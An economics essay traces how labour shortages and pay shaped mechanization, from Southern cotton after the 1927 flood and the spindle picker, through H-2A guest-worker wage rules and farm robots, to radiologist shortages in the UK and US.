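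The same contract made a tractor a poor investment. Suppose a plantation needs 40 families to pick its cotton but only 30 to plough, plant and cultivate it. A tractor would reduce the 30 to 20. But if the planter must house all 40 families from January to be sure of having them in October, the tractor saves almost nothing. Growers in California did buy tractors, and relied on migrants for the harvest.

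Whatley (1985) argues in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South* that when labour became more expensive, planters set up more small tenancies, which were impossible to mechanize, instead of buying machinery. If that is right, higher labour costs led planters to change their contracts with workers, whereas the theory of induced innovation would predict new machines.

Planters tried to stop workers from leaving. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, describe laws that barred planters from hiring each other's workers and made it a crime to be unemployed and without housing. Planters offered Black workers protection from white violence, and also used threats of violence to control them. Heinicke and Grove add that growers acted together to try to keep regional wages down. Historians disagree about how well these efforts worked. But when planters complained of a shortage,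 they were partly complaining that workers had escaped these controls.

### The flood of 1927

In 1927 the levees along the lower Mississippi broke in 145 places and the river flooded 26,000 square miles. Red Cross camps took in 45 per cent of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Local planters in effect controlled the camps and used them to hold on to their workers.

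Planters who wanted their workers back applied to the Red Cross, which then issued the workers passes. One large company, Delta & Pine Land, set up its own camp and brought its workers there by special train. In a camp run by Will Percy, the son of a leading planter, Black refugees had to work without pay and wear labour tags to get food. In May the National Guard caught and whipped 21 Black workers who had tried to escape from a camp. Some planters withheld rations, saying that free food would "spoil" the workers.

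Many families left anyway. In parts of the Delta that could not grow a crop that year, two-thirds to four-fifths of the families had left by November. An engineering magazine noted that farm-machinery salesmen were busy. Will Percy's father, LeRoy, thought the most serious problem for planters was "the loss of labor, which is great and is continuing".

Hornbeck and Naidu used the flood as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some places and spares similar ones. It is usually hard to tell whether workers left because of machines or growers bought machines because workers had left. Here the order is clear, because the flood drove people out before planters changed how they farmed.

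The study follows 163 cotton counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. Its method is much like Clemens and colleagues' comparison of bracero states, but it uses the share of each county that was flooded instead of the bracero share. For each year, it estimates how much the gap between a fully flooded county and a dry one in the same state had changed since before the flood. The results below also adjust for each county's earlier history, distance from the river, terrain, location and suitability for cotton and corn. They are converted from logarithms to percentages.

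| Flooded counties relative to dry ones | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of population | −13% | −15% | −18% | −16% | −14% |
| Value of farm equipment | −7% | +46% | – | – | +124% |
| Tractors | +60% | +159% | – | – | +58% |
| Mules and horses | +5% | +17% | – | −37% | – |
| Average farm size | +4% | +20% | +62% | +119% | +106% |

Chance could explain the 1930 differences in equipment, animals and farm size, and the 1970 difference in the Black share. The other differences are statistically significant.

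By 1940, well before anyone could buy a mechanical cotton picker, the flooded counties had nearly 50% more farm equipment than they would have had if they had kept pace with the dry ones. The increase in tractors is smaller than it looks because there were so few to begin with. It amounts to about four extra tractors for every 100 farms.

Much of the recorded increase in farm size may reflect tenants losing their plots, because the census counted each sharecropper's plot as a farm. A plantation with 40 sharecroppers appeared as 40 farms. If the planter dismissed them and worked the land as a single unit, the census recorded one large farm, although the owner was the same.

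The total population of flooded counties hardly changed relative to dry counties, because the number of white residents rose as the Black population fell. But planters had lost Black workers, whose wages they had been able to hold down. Hornbeck and Naidu have no county wage figures, but in their model white workers cost planters more, so losing Black workers gives planters a reason to mechanize even if other people move in.

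The study traced 1,186 Black residents from the 1920 census to the 1930 census to see where they went. Those from flooded counties were 14 percentage points more likely to have left their county and 18 points more likely to have left their state, but only 7 points more likely to have left the South. So more than half of the extra moves across state lines ended elsewhere in the region. The sample is small and census matching produces some errors, but the flood seems to have led many families to move to other Southern states rather than to Northern cities such as Chicago.

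The gap between the flooded counties and the others opened after 1930 and kept growing, which doesn't fit the explanation that the flood simply destroyed old equipment and farmers bought better replacements. In that case, the flooded counties should have pulled ahead at once, and the others should have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Hornbeck and Naidu also compared counties near other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, with counties further away, and found no similar change.

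The results for the 1950s and 1960s are less certain. Much of the flooded land was in the Delta, which suited the mechanical picker when it arrived, and the adjustments for terrain and crops may not fully account for that advantage. Hornbeck and Naidu also say that other causes are harder to rule out in later decades.

Land values did not jump after the flood, which suggests that buyers did not expect mechanization to make farms more profitable. Planters, like the growers who lost their braceros, seem to have had a financial reason to fight to keep low-paid workers.

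### Federal payments and tractors in the 1930s

During the Depression, planters adopted tractors when labour was plentiful rather than scarce. In 1933 the federal government began paying landowners to grow less cotton under the Agricultural Adjustment Act. Whatley argues in *Labor for the Picking* (1983) that the payments made rights to land more valuable but did not guarantee tenants a share, which gave landlords a reason to get rid of them. With so many displaced tenants and unemployed people nearby, planters could also count on finding pickers in the autumn.

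This removed the obstacle to using tractors. The planter in the example could now let 20 of the 40 families go, plough with a tractor and hire the extra pickers he needed by the day in October. Landlords began replacing sharecroppers and mules with day labour and tractors in the 1930s, without a successful mechanical cotton picker. Before the Depression, informed observers had expected sharecropping to last until someone built one.

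In Whatley's account, then, tractors spread because pickers were plentiful. This is consistent with the flood study, since planters had less reason to organize plantations around yearly contracts if their sharecroppers had left or if they could hire pickers by the day. The flood results also hold when Hornbeck and Naidu adjust for how much New Deal money each county received.

### How the spindle picker works

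A cotton picker has to remove fibre from an open boll without tearing up the plant or collecting leaves and dirt. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents for harvesting cotton over about a century, but no successful machine until 1942. Angus Campbell, a Chicago inventor, built his first picker in 1889 and travelled south every year for 20 years to test improvements. One observer told him that his cotton "ain't clean enough for a dog to lie on", according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*.

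The successful design uses rows of moist, barbed metal spindles that rotate through the plants as the machine drives along. Cotton catches on the barbs and comes away from the dry husk, or bur. International Harvester's first commercial model picked one row at a time from the back of a tractor, which the driver had to steer down the field in reverse.

Farmers in Texas and Oklahoma used a simpler machine than the cotton picker, the stripper, which pulls nearly everything off the plant and leaves the cleaning to the cotton gin. Most economic studies of the picker leave out both states for this reason. On the plains of the Texas Panhandle, farmers adopted the stripper almost entirely because they were short of workers. Print's *Lessons From Cotton's Slow-Motion Robot Takeover* reproduces an account of the bumper crop of 1926, when farmers who couldn't find enough pickers turned to home-made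 strippers, which were wagon beds with long comb teeth across the front, drawn by horses or mules.

Low pay was one reason the spindle picker took so long. Whatley (1987), in *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization*, puts the cost of hand-picking a 500-pound bale at $16.29 in the late 1920s and $7.29 in the 1930s. Whatley considers a machine that costs $1,500 to buy, lasts ten years and costs $5 a bale to run. At 6 per cent interest, the purchase would cost about $204 a year. The machine would have had to pick 18 bales a year to cover that through savings over hand-picking at 1920s pay, and 89 at 1930s pay.

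The Second World War reversed the position, and cotton pickers' real pay more than doubled. International Harvester had a working model of a mechanical picker in 1942, but the War Production Board refused it permission to build a factory in 1943, and regular production began only in 1948. The rural Black population of the South fell by 21 per cent between 1940 and 1950, when very few Southern farms had a mechanical picker. Most of those who left in the 1940s therefore cannot have lost their jobs to that machine, though tractors may have displaced some of them.

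### Why the South was slow to use it

The costs in the table are Grove and Heinicke's estimates, in cents per pound of cleaned cotton at 1960 prices. The adoption dates come from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) and are averages across the states in each region.

| Region | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 | Machines pick 10% of crop | Machines pick 90% of crop |
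|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 | 1951 | about 1962 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 | 1953 | about 1967 |
| Southeast | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 | 1960 | about 1969 |

Costs explain fairly well the order in which the regions mechanized. Growers in the dry West could run a machine for about four times as many hours a season as those in the South, which spread its price over more cotton. In the Southeast, where many fields were small or hilly, machine picking did not become consistently cheaper than hand picking until 1961.

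Grove and Heinicke attribute most of the Delta's delay in adopting the machine to weeds. Costs don't explain it, since the machine was cheaper there from the start. In the humid South, workers still had to thin and weed cotton with hoes until the late 1950s. Planters who kept families for hoeing in early summer also had them available for picking in the autumn, just as planters had once kept families for the harvest and therefore used them for ploughing. Planters could run a cotton farm with almost no resident workers only after chemical weedkillers replaced hoeing. Growers in the Southeast, who adopted the machine last, made the change fastest.

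Some planters mechanized slowly because they felt obligated to their workers. A study of Delta plantations in the 1950s found that some owners would not dismiss families to make room for a machine, and replaced them only after they left. The claim that machines had displaced nobody was probably true on plantations like these.

Heinicke and Grove doubt that Southern customs such as paternalism and racial discrimination did much to slow adoption of the picker once it was on sale. The Delta reached the 10 per cent mark only two years after the West but seven years before the Southeast, although its social system was similar to the Southeast's. This result depends on the threshold, because at 20 per cent both gaps are about four years. The comparison also doesn't refute most of Whatley's argument, because that argument concerns tractors and the invention of the picker, and the yearly contract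 had largely broken down by the 1950s.

### Factory wages or cheaper machines?

The best-known estimate supporting the planters' version comes from Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*. They built a statistical model of the market for cotton pickers in 12 states, with one equation for the supply of pickers and another for growers' demand. They call the loss of pickers to higher factory pay the pull effect, and the fall in demand caused by cheaper machine picking the push effect. They attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to pull and 21 per cent to push.

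The real piece rate for picking cotton fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964. Grove and Heinicke think this is hard to reconcile with the view that pickers were mainly leaving for factories, because growers would then have had to raise pay to keep the rest.

That is strong evidence that growers' demand for workers was shrinking, but the pull effect could still have been large. Where growers can use a machine, its cost limits what they will pay pickers, so cheaper machines can lower pay even while many workers are leaving for better jobs.

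Grove and Heinicke also object that Peterson and Kislev's figures run from 1930 to 1964, although growers could not buy a commercial spindle picker until 1948. For the earlier years, Peterson and Kislev had to construct a price for machine picking, partly from what farmers paid for wheat harvesting. Grove and Heinicke add that the percentages divide the decline between only two causes, leaving out cotton prices and federal programmes.

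Grove and Heinicke therefore made new estimates for the same 12 states from 1949 to 1964. They had no count of hours worked, so they measured the amount of cotton picked by hand, which fell by about 9 per cent a year. They used the full cost of hand picking, including recruitment, transport and housing. They also took into account the wages that unskilled workers could expect in the places where migrants actually went.

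The results depend on how the model treats yields. When the crop is heavier, growers have more cotton to pick and pickers can earn more in a day, so yields should affect both the demand for pickers and the supply. Peterson and Kislev let yields affect only the supply. The table shows how much of the yearly decline each cause explains in four versions of the model. A minus sign means the cause worked against the decline.

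| Cause | Yields affect supply and demand | Yields affect supply only | Single equation | Single equation, adjusted for each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machines | 47% | 10% | 56% | 65% |
| Lower cotton prices | 3% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Higher pay outside farming | 4% | 26% | −7% | −4% |

When Grove and Heinicke treat yields the way Peterson and Kislev did, pull again outweighs push by nearly three to one. Even then, pay outside farming explains only about a quarter of the total decline. In the other three versions of their analysis, cheaper machines explain around half or more.

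The low estimates of the effect of outside pay are doubtful. States with high yields also tended to have high factory wages, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and it makes little sense that better jobs elsewhere would increase hand picking. The first version also implies that growers hardly cared what pickers cost, which is implausible when they could use a machine instead. If growers had refused to raise pay at all, the pull effect would explain about a third of the decline, using the same estimate of how many workers outside jobs drew away. So pull probably mattered more than Grove and Heinicke's preferred figures suggest, though still less than Peterson and Kislev's figures do.

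All four versions also leave most of the decline unexplained. Rising yields should have increased the need for pickers, and once yields are included, the listed causes account for 13 to 45 per cent of the decline.

The federal government caused part of the remainder. From 1956 to 1958, and again in 1964, the Soil Bank programme paid farmers to take land out of cotton. In 1958 it removed 4.9 million acres, equal to 29 per cent of the 1956 planting. Grove and Heinicke estimate that, allowing for other causes, hand picking was at least 14 per cent lower in the years the programme ran. A family that lost its work this way did not leave for a factory job and was not replaced by a machine. People who moved to a city rarely came back, so a temporary programme may have removed some of them from cotton permanently.

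### Differences between regions and decades

The Soil Bank mattered mainly in the South. Farmers in Georgia planted only 43 per cent of the cotton acreage the government allowed them in 1958, while those in California and Arizona, whose land yielded twice as much, planted over 90 per cent. Heinicke and Grove estimated the causes separately for the two regions between 1949 and 1964:

| | South | West |
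|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in hand picking | 7.2% | 18% |
| Share due to cheaper machines | 41% | 31% |
| Share due to lower cotton prices | 24% | almost none |
| Share due to higher pay outside farming | 11% | 8% |

The Western figures come from only three states, and Heinicke and Grove took some of their assumptions from other studies because their own estimates for the West made no sense. The Southern figures are more reliable. They suggest that many planters on poor land were giving up cotton altogether, which put pickers out of work whether or not anyone bought a machine.

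The answer depends as much on the decade as on the region. The historian Gavin Wright described the 1940s as a decade of pull and the 1950s as a decade of push, and changes in pay support this. Pickers' real pay more than doubled during the war, when factories and the armed forces were taking workers, and fell after 1949, when growers had machines. Grove and Heinicke accept that Peterson and Kislev's result may fit the war years better than the years after.

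Planters' fear of losing workers outlasted the wartime shortage. In 1950, between 75 and 100 growers in South Carolina bought mechanical pickers in case they ran short of workers, but kept having their cotton picked by hand. As late as 1962, the US Department of Labor reported that a shortage of hand pickers at the seasonal peak was encouraging mechanization in the Delta states. The cost of hand picking there had fallen by about a quarter since 1949, so growers were evidently not raising pay to attract more workers.

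### Where the pickers went

The cotton picker was only one cause of the Great Migration. The first large wave, from 1910 to 1930, ended before the machine existed. In an earlier study, Heinicke estimated that the picker caused at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s.

Grove and Heinicke note that some pickers who lost their work stayed nearby or moved to small towns, while those with the best prospects were more likely to go north. They suggest this may be one reason the old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the United States. Proposals to retrain or relocate displaced farm workers failed, although the government later gave such help to workers who lost their jobs to imports.

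Mechanization also changed what planters wanted from politics. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern landowners had used their influence in Congress to block federal welfare programmes, because welfare would have made field workers less dependent on them. Once machines were picking the cotton, planters no longer needed a large supply of cheap labour, and their representatives stopped blocking the programmes.

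## Fruit and vegetable picking today: guest workers, deportations and robots

People still pick most of the fresh fruit and vegetables grown in the United States, more than half a century after researchers forecast that farms would soon need no seasonal workers. The government is again cutting off part of growers' workforce, through deportations and a nearly closed border, and officials have suggested using machines instead. But in 2025 the government made guest workers cheaper to hire, which gives growers less reason to buy machines.

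### Who picks the crops

Growers who can't find local workers for seasonal jobs can hire foreigners on H-2A visas, which have no annual limit. The U.S. Department of Labor certified 398,258 H-2A positions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2025). The Farm Bureau economist Cameron Castillo reports that it certified 317,619 four years earlier. Certifications rose by another 17 per cent in the first half of fiscal 2026. But growers requested slightly fewer positions between April and June 2026 than in the same months of 2025, so growth may have slowed since.

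The American Farm Bureau Federation, which represents farmers, says that only 80 per cent of certified positions lead to a visa, so the positions certified in 2025 probably brought in about 320,000 people. Guest workers make up roughly a sixth of the agricultural workforce, according to *Trump’s farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year* (Wallace, 2026).

Most other crop workers have settled in the United States. In a government survey for 2021–22, only 3 per cent of crop workers followed the harvests from place to place, and about 42 per cent said they had no authorization to work in the country. The workforce is also ageing. The share of workers who were 44 or older rose from less than 15 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2021–22.

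Fewer young people are coming from Mexico to replace them. Charlton and colleagues report that people in rural Mexico are leaving farm work, as Americans did in the mid-twentieth century. Higher US farm pay slows this change but does not reverse it.

Farm pay has risen relative to other pay, as one would expect if farm workers were becoming scarcer. In 1990 the average farm worker below supervisor level earned just over half as much as a comparable worker in the private sector outside farming. By 2022 the figure was higher, but still only 60 per cent.

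### How the government sets guest workers' pay

Growers can hire H-2A workers on much the same conditions as braceros. Too few US workers must be available, and hiring foreigners must not harm US workers' pay or conditions. To enforce the second condition, the Department of Labor sets a minimum called the Adverse Effect Wage Rate. Employers must pay the highest of this rate, the prevailing wage, any union rate, and the federal and state minimum wages. The Adverse Effect Wage Rate has historically been the highest of these for most H-2A workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Concise History of Wage Regulations for the H-2A Agricultural Worker Visa*. From 1987 to 2025 it almost always equalled the average hourly pay of field and livestock workers in a state or region, much like the average that growers had to offer braceros from 1962. In 2025 it ranged from $14.83 in Arkansas,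 Louisiana and Mississippi to $19.97 in California.

The rate also limits what growers have reason to pay local workers. The average farm worker in Mexico earned about $1.59 an hour in 2022, so the department assumes that growers can find as many guest workers as they want at any rate it is likely to set. If they can, they never need to pay a local worker more than a guest worker costs.

Guest workers cost growers well above the hourly rate. Growers must also provide housing and transport and pay fees, which come to at least $10,000 per worker. Over a season of 1,000 hours, this adds at least $10 an hour to the 2025 national average rate of $17.74.

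Growers who spend nearly $28 an hour on a guest worker presumably doubt they could hire local people for less. But they rarely find out, because the rules require them to advertise the job at the H-2A rate, not at $28. Growers may also be willing to pay extra for guest workers because these workers can't easily leave for another employer in the middle of a harvest.

### The pay cut of October 2025

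The Department of Agriculture ended its Farm Labor Survey, the source of the average, in August 2025. On 2 October the Department of Labor introduced a new method without first asking for public comment. It explained its reasons in *Adverse Effect Wage Rate Methodology for the Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* (2025).

The new rates come from a survey of mostly non-farm employers. The department split jobs into two skill levels and expected 92 per cent to fall into the lower one, where the rate is roughly the 17th percentile of pay. It then lowered the rates to account for the free housing guest workers receive. Martin (2025), in *DOL Reduces Wages for H-2A Workers*, points out that two-thirds of the workers whose wages determine the new rates are hand packers, most in non-farm warehouses such as Amazon's.

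In Louisiana the minimum for most guest workers fell 44 per cent, from $14.83 to $8.24 an hour. In California the new formula gave $13.45, but the state's minimum wage of $16.90 applied.

The department justified the cut by pointing to a labour shortage. It said that farms had long relied on unauthorized migrants, that the border was now almost closed to them, and that deportations would soon remove many of those already in the country. It did not believe that Americans would take their places, and it said that growers of fruit, vegetables and nuts could not "immediately" mechanize. It warned that without cheaper guest workers the country risked food shortages.

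The department cited its own certification of at least 97 per cent of the positions growers requested in recent years as evidence that Americans did not want the jobs. The Farm Bureau, which represents farmers, found that only 182 of more than 415,000 positions advertised in fiscal 2025 drew a domestic applicant, according to an analysis reprinted in Western Ag Network's *New AFBF Market Intel Report Reveals H-2A Program Use Continues to Soar*.

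Both figures depend on the pay and conditions in the advertisements. They are also weak evidence about people who already do farm work, since crop workers in the government's survey had been with the same employer for eight years on average and had no need to answer an advertisement. But with only 182 applicants, a modest pay rise would probably not have filled most of these jobs with local people.

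The department also argued that the old rates had risen too fast, by 5.5 per cent a year since 2019, compared with 4.4 per cent for private-sector pay outside farming. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, replied that over 20 years the rates had grown almost exactly as fast as the pay of other low-wage workers. The two comparisons can both be true because they cover different periods and different groups of workers.

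Cutting the minimum rate can increase the official shortage. In the invented farm district from the first section, farms want 950 pickers at $1.10 an hour and 750 local people are willing to work, so the government would certify 200 guest workers. If it cuts the minimum to $1.00, farms want 1,000 pickers and only 700 local people are willing. The certified shortage rises to 300, although local people are just as willing as before to work at any given wage. Of the 100 extra guest workers, 50 do new work and 50 replace local people who have left.

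The department expected growers to respond in much this way and hire about 119,000 more guest workers. But when it counted the benefit, it assumed these jobs would not otherwise have existed and made no allowance for local workers who might leave.

### Who pays for the cut

The Department of Labor estimated that the new rates would move about $2.46 billion a year from guest workers to their employers. Other farm workers could lose money too, because growers who pay guest workers less can also offer less to everyone else. The Economic Policy Institute's *Farmworker pay will fall sharply under Trump’s rule* puts the total loss in 2026 at $4.4 billion to $5.4 billion, or 10 to 12 per cent of all farm workers' pay. Workers without H-2A visas would bear about three-fifths of that loss. This projection depends on how closely other farm pay follows the H-2A rate.

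Guest workers may already have been earning less than the rules require. Wallace cites a government report that found violations, most often over pay, in 84 per cent of the Labor Department's investigations of H-2A employers between 2018 and 2023. Investigators probably concentrate on employers they suspect, so the rate among all employers is likely lower.

The United Farm Workers, its foundation and 18 farm workers sued over the rule in November 2025. In May 2026 Judge Kirk Sherriff of the federal district court in eastern California refused to suspend it while the case continued, because the workers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declines to Halt DOL Wage Cut for Seasonal Farmworkers* (2026). On 26 August he ruled in their favour. He found that the department had set pay for most guest workers "well below the relevant market wages"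 without reasonably considering whether this protected US workers, and that it had no good reason to skip public comment.

Sherriff left the lower rates in force while the department writes a new method. If it does not finish by 30 December 2026, the earlier rates return. Employers may eventually owe back pay for work done since 2 September. The U.S. Department of Labor's *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) says that they owe nothing yet and that the department will oppose any such payments.

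### Deportations and the promise of automation

In June 2025 President Trump acknowledged that his immigration policy was taking "very good, long-time workers" away from farmers, and that the workers' jobs were almost impossible to fill. In July the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said that mass deportations would continue and that farms would move towards automation and an entirely American workforce. Three months later the Department of Labor told growers that neither machines nor Americans could replace the missing workers soon.

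It is unclear how many workers farms have lost. The Department of Labor's figure of 225,000 comes from a study of what mass deportations might do, not from a count of people who had left. The department also cited 4,241 confirmed voluntary departures from the country in July 2025, but that number is small compared with the farm workforce and was not limited to farm workers. Farms could have lost many more workers than this, since some people stay at home to avoid arrest.

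The Farm Labor Survey, which recorded employment as well as pay, would have helped to answer the question, but the Department of Agriculture cancelled the collection that would have covered July and October. The survey's last results put average pay for field and livestock workers at $18.46 an hour in January 2025 and $18.43 in April, so pay did not jump in the first months of the new policy.

The best estimate of how losing workers affects harvests comes from Zachariah Rutledge and Pierre Mérel, whose study the department cites. They found that a 10 per cent fall in the farm workforce can reduce fruit and vegetable production by as much as 4.2 per cent. The department reasoned, probably correctly, that the damage would be far greater if all unauthorized workers left. But the estimate also suggests that growers can make up for more than half of a moderate loss of workers.

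Martin compares the current policy with that of the mid-1950s, when the government deported many Mexicans while relaxing the rules for braceros, whose number doubled within a few years. He expects growers to respond to lower H-2A pay as they did then, by building housing for guest workers instead of investing in machines. The department predicts more than 500,000 H-2A positions by 2030, which Martin notes would exceed the peak of the Bracero Program. If a fifth of positions still went without a visa, however, the number of workers would be slightly below that peak.

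If Martin is right, deportations encourage growers to mechanize by making labour scarcer, but cheap guest workers remove much of that incentive.

### What the machines can do

Machines guided by cameras and AI have advanced furthest in jobs that come before the harvest. Lettuce growers plant more seeds than they need and then thin the seedlings, a job that most California farms used to do with hoes. An automated thinner identifies the plants with a camera and sprays the unwanted ones. Charlton and colleagues report a 2017 trial of four such machines:

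| Per acre of lettuce | By hand | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 7.31 | 2.03 |
| Labour cost | $112.70 | $43.40 |

The saving of $69 an acre does not account for the cost of the machine. The figures also imply that the machine's operator earned about $21 an hour, compared with $15 for someone thinning by hand. However, the machine eliminated almost three-quarters of the work.

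Weeding robots save less. Ordinary cultivators clear the ground between rows, and people then weed within the rows by hand, which costs $250 to $450 a hectare. In a 2016 trial, a robotic cultivator that could tell crops from weeds cut hand-weeding time by 20 to 45 per cent. That would save roughly $50 to $200 a hectare, again before the cost of the machine. Newer machines probably do better. Martin writes that robots with lasers have replaced hand weeders in many crops, though he gives no figures. John Deere's See & Spray, another AI system, uses 58 per cent less herbicide than spraying a whole field, so it mainly saves chemicals, not labour.

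Picking is harder, because the robot has to find each ripe fruit among the leaves and remove it without bruising it. The developers of one apple robot reported in 2017 that its single arm picked an apple every second by suction, while a typical worker on a platform took a second and a half. But they tested it on trees trained along a V-shaped trellis, pruned to a depth of about 25 centimetres and thinned so that no two apples hung together. Like the tomato harvester, the robot needed a different kind of plant. Charlton and colleagues do not say how many apples it missed or damaged. Abundant Robotics, the company that developed the robot, closed in 2021.

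Strawberry-picking robots have reached field trials. Hankins, Kim and Villacis write in *Automation or Augmentation?* (2026) that growers "may soon" be able to rely on commercially viable robots, so evidently the robots were not yet commercially viable at the time.

Even a proven machine can take decades to spread. Engineers developed a way of drying raisins on the vine in the 1960s. It needs about 4.5 hours of labour per ton, including work after the harvest, compared with about 19 for picking by hand and drying on trays. It also doubles the yield. Charlton and colleagues calculate that at 2016 wages, switching was worth the cost of $13,994 an acre for new vines, trellises and equipment. Yet by 2017 growers used the method on only about 9 per cent of California's raisin acreage.

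Patents suggest that farm inventors have not concentrated on replacing pickers. In *Sensing, Thinking, Doing*, Onel, Brito and colleagues sorted US patents by the kind of AI they appeared to contain. Between 2013 and 2023, about 13 per cent of farm AI patents involved physical work by robots and similar machines, compared with 20 per cent of AI patents in other industries. Most farm patents were for software that helps managers predict and plan. The sorting is rough, and some of the planning software may steer machinery. Still, robots would probably have a larger share if a shortage of pickers were directing invention as strongly as San found it did after 1964.

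Large farms will probably buy picking robots first. Hankins and colleagues report that 68 per cent of large family farms use yield monitors or maps of yields and soils, compared with 13 per cent of small ones. Expensive robots could therefore concentrate production on fewer, larger farms, as the tomato harvester did.

### Too few workers, or too little pay?

Charlton and colleagues expect the supply of farm workers to keep shrinking whatever the United States does about immigration. They think machines will displace far fewer people than they did in the 1960s, because fewer people want the work. They also expect the remaining workers to be more productive and growers to be able to pay them more. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) similarly concluded in *The State of Food and Agriculture 2022*, which covers farm automation worldwide, that fear of mass displacement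 is not well founded, except where rural workers are plentiful and poorly paid. It advised governments not to subsidize automation in those places.

Charlton and colleagues also cite research by Timothy Richards, who found lasting shortages of harvest workers in California and concluded that the crops did not earn enough to cover the wages that would attract more people. If he is right, higher pay would end the shortage partly because some growers would stop growing these crops. The United States already imports 60 per cent of its fresh fruit and 35 per cent of its fresh vegetables, and more production could move abroad, as white asparagus did.

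Critics of the pay cut point to farm workers' already low wages, which in 2024 were among the lowest in the US labour market, according to the Economic Policy Institute. A lack of applicants for hard seasonal work at such low wages does not show how many people would do it for higher pay. The 2025 rule then lowered pay when the Department of Labor itself said that the loss of unauthorized workers would "significantly increase labor costs".

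Both sides can be right about different groups of workers. The supply of settled farm workers seems to be falling, and the rise in farm pay relative to other pay supports Charlton and colleagues on this. But a lasting shortage also requires guest workers to become scarce, and there is little sign of that yet. Even at $8.24 an hour, Louisiana's growers offer four to five times what farm workers earn in Mexico. Visa figures for 2026 would be a better test than certifications, since they would show whether growers could still fill the jobs after cutting pay.

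US policy caused the sudden part of the labour shortage, because the government chose to close the border and deport people who were already doing the work. Rural Mexico's move away from farming and the ageing of the workforce also contribute, but US policy did not cause them. Visa rules also determine which farms can replace the lost workers. Dairies, mushroom farms and many greenhouses need workers all year, so they can hardly use seasonal H-2A visas. This gives them a stronger reason to automate than a strawberry grower who can bring in a crew for the season.

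The visa also affects who would lose work if picking robots succeed. On farms that rely on H-2A crews, robots would mostly displace workers who go home to Mexico when the harvest and their contracts end. Growers could stop requesting these workers without dismissing anyone, and the lost jobs would not appear in US unemployment figures.

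## AI in radiology, elder care and trucking

Hospitals, nursing homes and trucking firms say they are short of workers all year, not just for a few weeks at harvest. Many now use or are testing AI and robots, and justify them by citing the shortage, much as harvester manufacturers did. In radiology and elder care, governments also decide much of what employers can spend, and how many people can train for the job or immigrate to do it.

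### Why radiologists are in short supply

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as CT scans and mammograms. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall at 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32 per cent, and projects that it will reach 40 per cent by 2030. Between 2020 and 2025 the number of consultants grew by 3.9 per cent a year and the number of complex scans by 5.9 per cent.

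The college estimates what safe and effective care would require, not how many jobs hospitals are trying to fill. Because hospitals were short of money, 38 per cent of radiology departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share in 2024. One radiologist who passed the specialty's exams in March found a job only in December, after hospitals had cancelled several posts. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology census reveals true scale of staff shortages in U.K*, an earlier census put the shortage at 1,669 radiologists but the number of jobs vacant for a year or more at just "over 200".

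The number of training places limits how many doctors can become radiologists. In 2025 there were 11 applicants for each first-year place, up from 4 in 2013, and at least 99 per cent of places fill every year. A hospital trust in England must pay half the annual cost of each place, so some trusts turn places down. In the rest of the UK, central health bodies pay the full cost.

In 2025 hospitals spent £362 million on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to get scans read. The college, which represents radiologists, calculates that this would have paid for 3,033 consultants, more than the shortfall. Hospitals couldn't have hired that many, because there aren't thousands of trained radiologists looking for jobs, and about three in ten NHS consultants already do some work for the outside companies. Still, it is hard to blame the shortfall on a lack of willing workers when hospitals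 freeze posts and then buy the same work elsewhere.

The US federal government limits doctors' hospital training through Medicare, its health insurance for older people, which pays for much of that training. Since 1997, Medicare has capped the number of training posts it funds at each hospital. Congress added 1,000 posts in 2021, spread over five years, according to the ACR Bulletin, a magazine of the American College of Radiology.

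Hospitals trained more radiologists despite the cap, so it can't be the whole explanation. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that training places rose by 33 per cent between 2010 and 2025, but the number of practising radiologists rose by only 12 per cent. Training a radiologist takes five or six years, and some of the new radiologists replaced people who had left. The number of radiologists per head of population hardly changed.

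Demand for radiologists has grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

American radiology therefore resembles the shortage that Arrow and Capron described for engineers. Raising pay further might persuade some radiologists to retire later, but it could not produce many new ones before the 2030s.

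Forecasts of these shortages have a mixed record. Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe* reported that the college expected the UK shortfall to reach 44 per cent, or 3,613 consultants, by 2025. The recorded shortfall was 1,300 consultants smaller, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the college has since refined its method.

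HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) summarizes research led by Eric Christensen, which projected that the number of US radiologists would grow from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 by 2055 without any more training places. The shortage was projected to last because the number of scans would grow too. Critics objected that the projections assumed AI would change nothing. In Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*, Christensen called the criticism fair and said, "We don't know how AI may change things."

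### Radiologists' jobs since AI arrived

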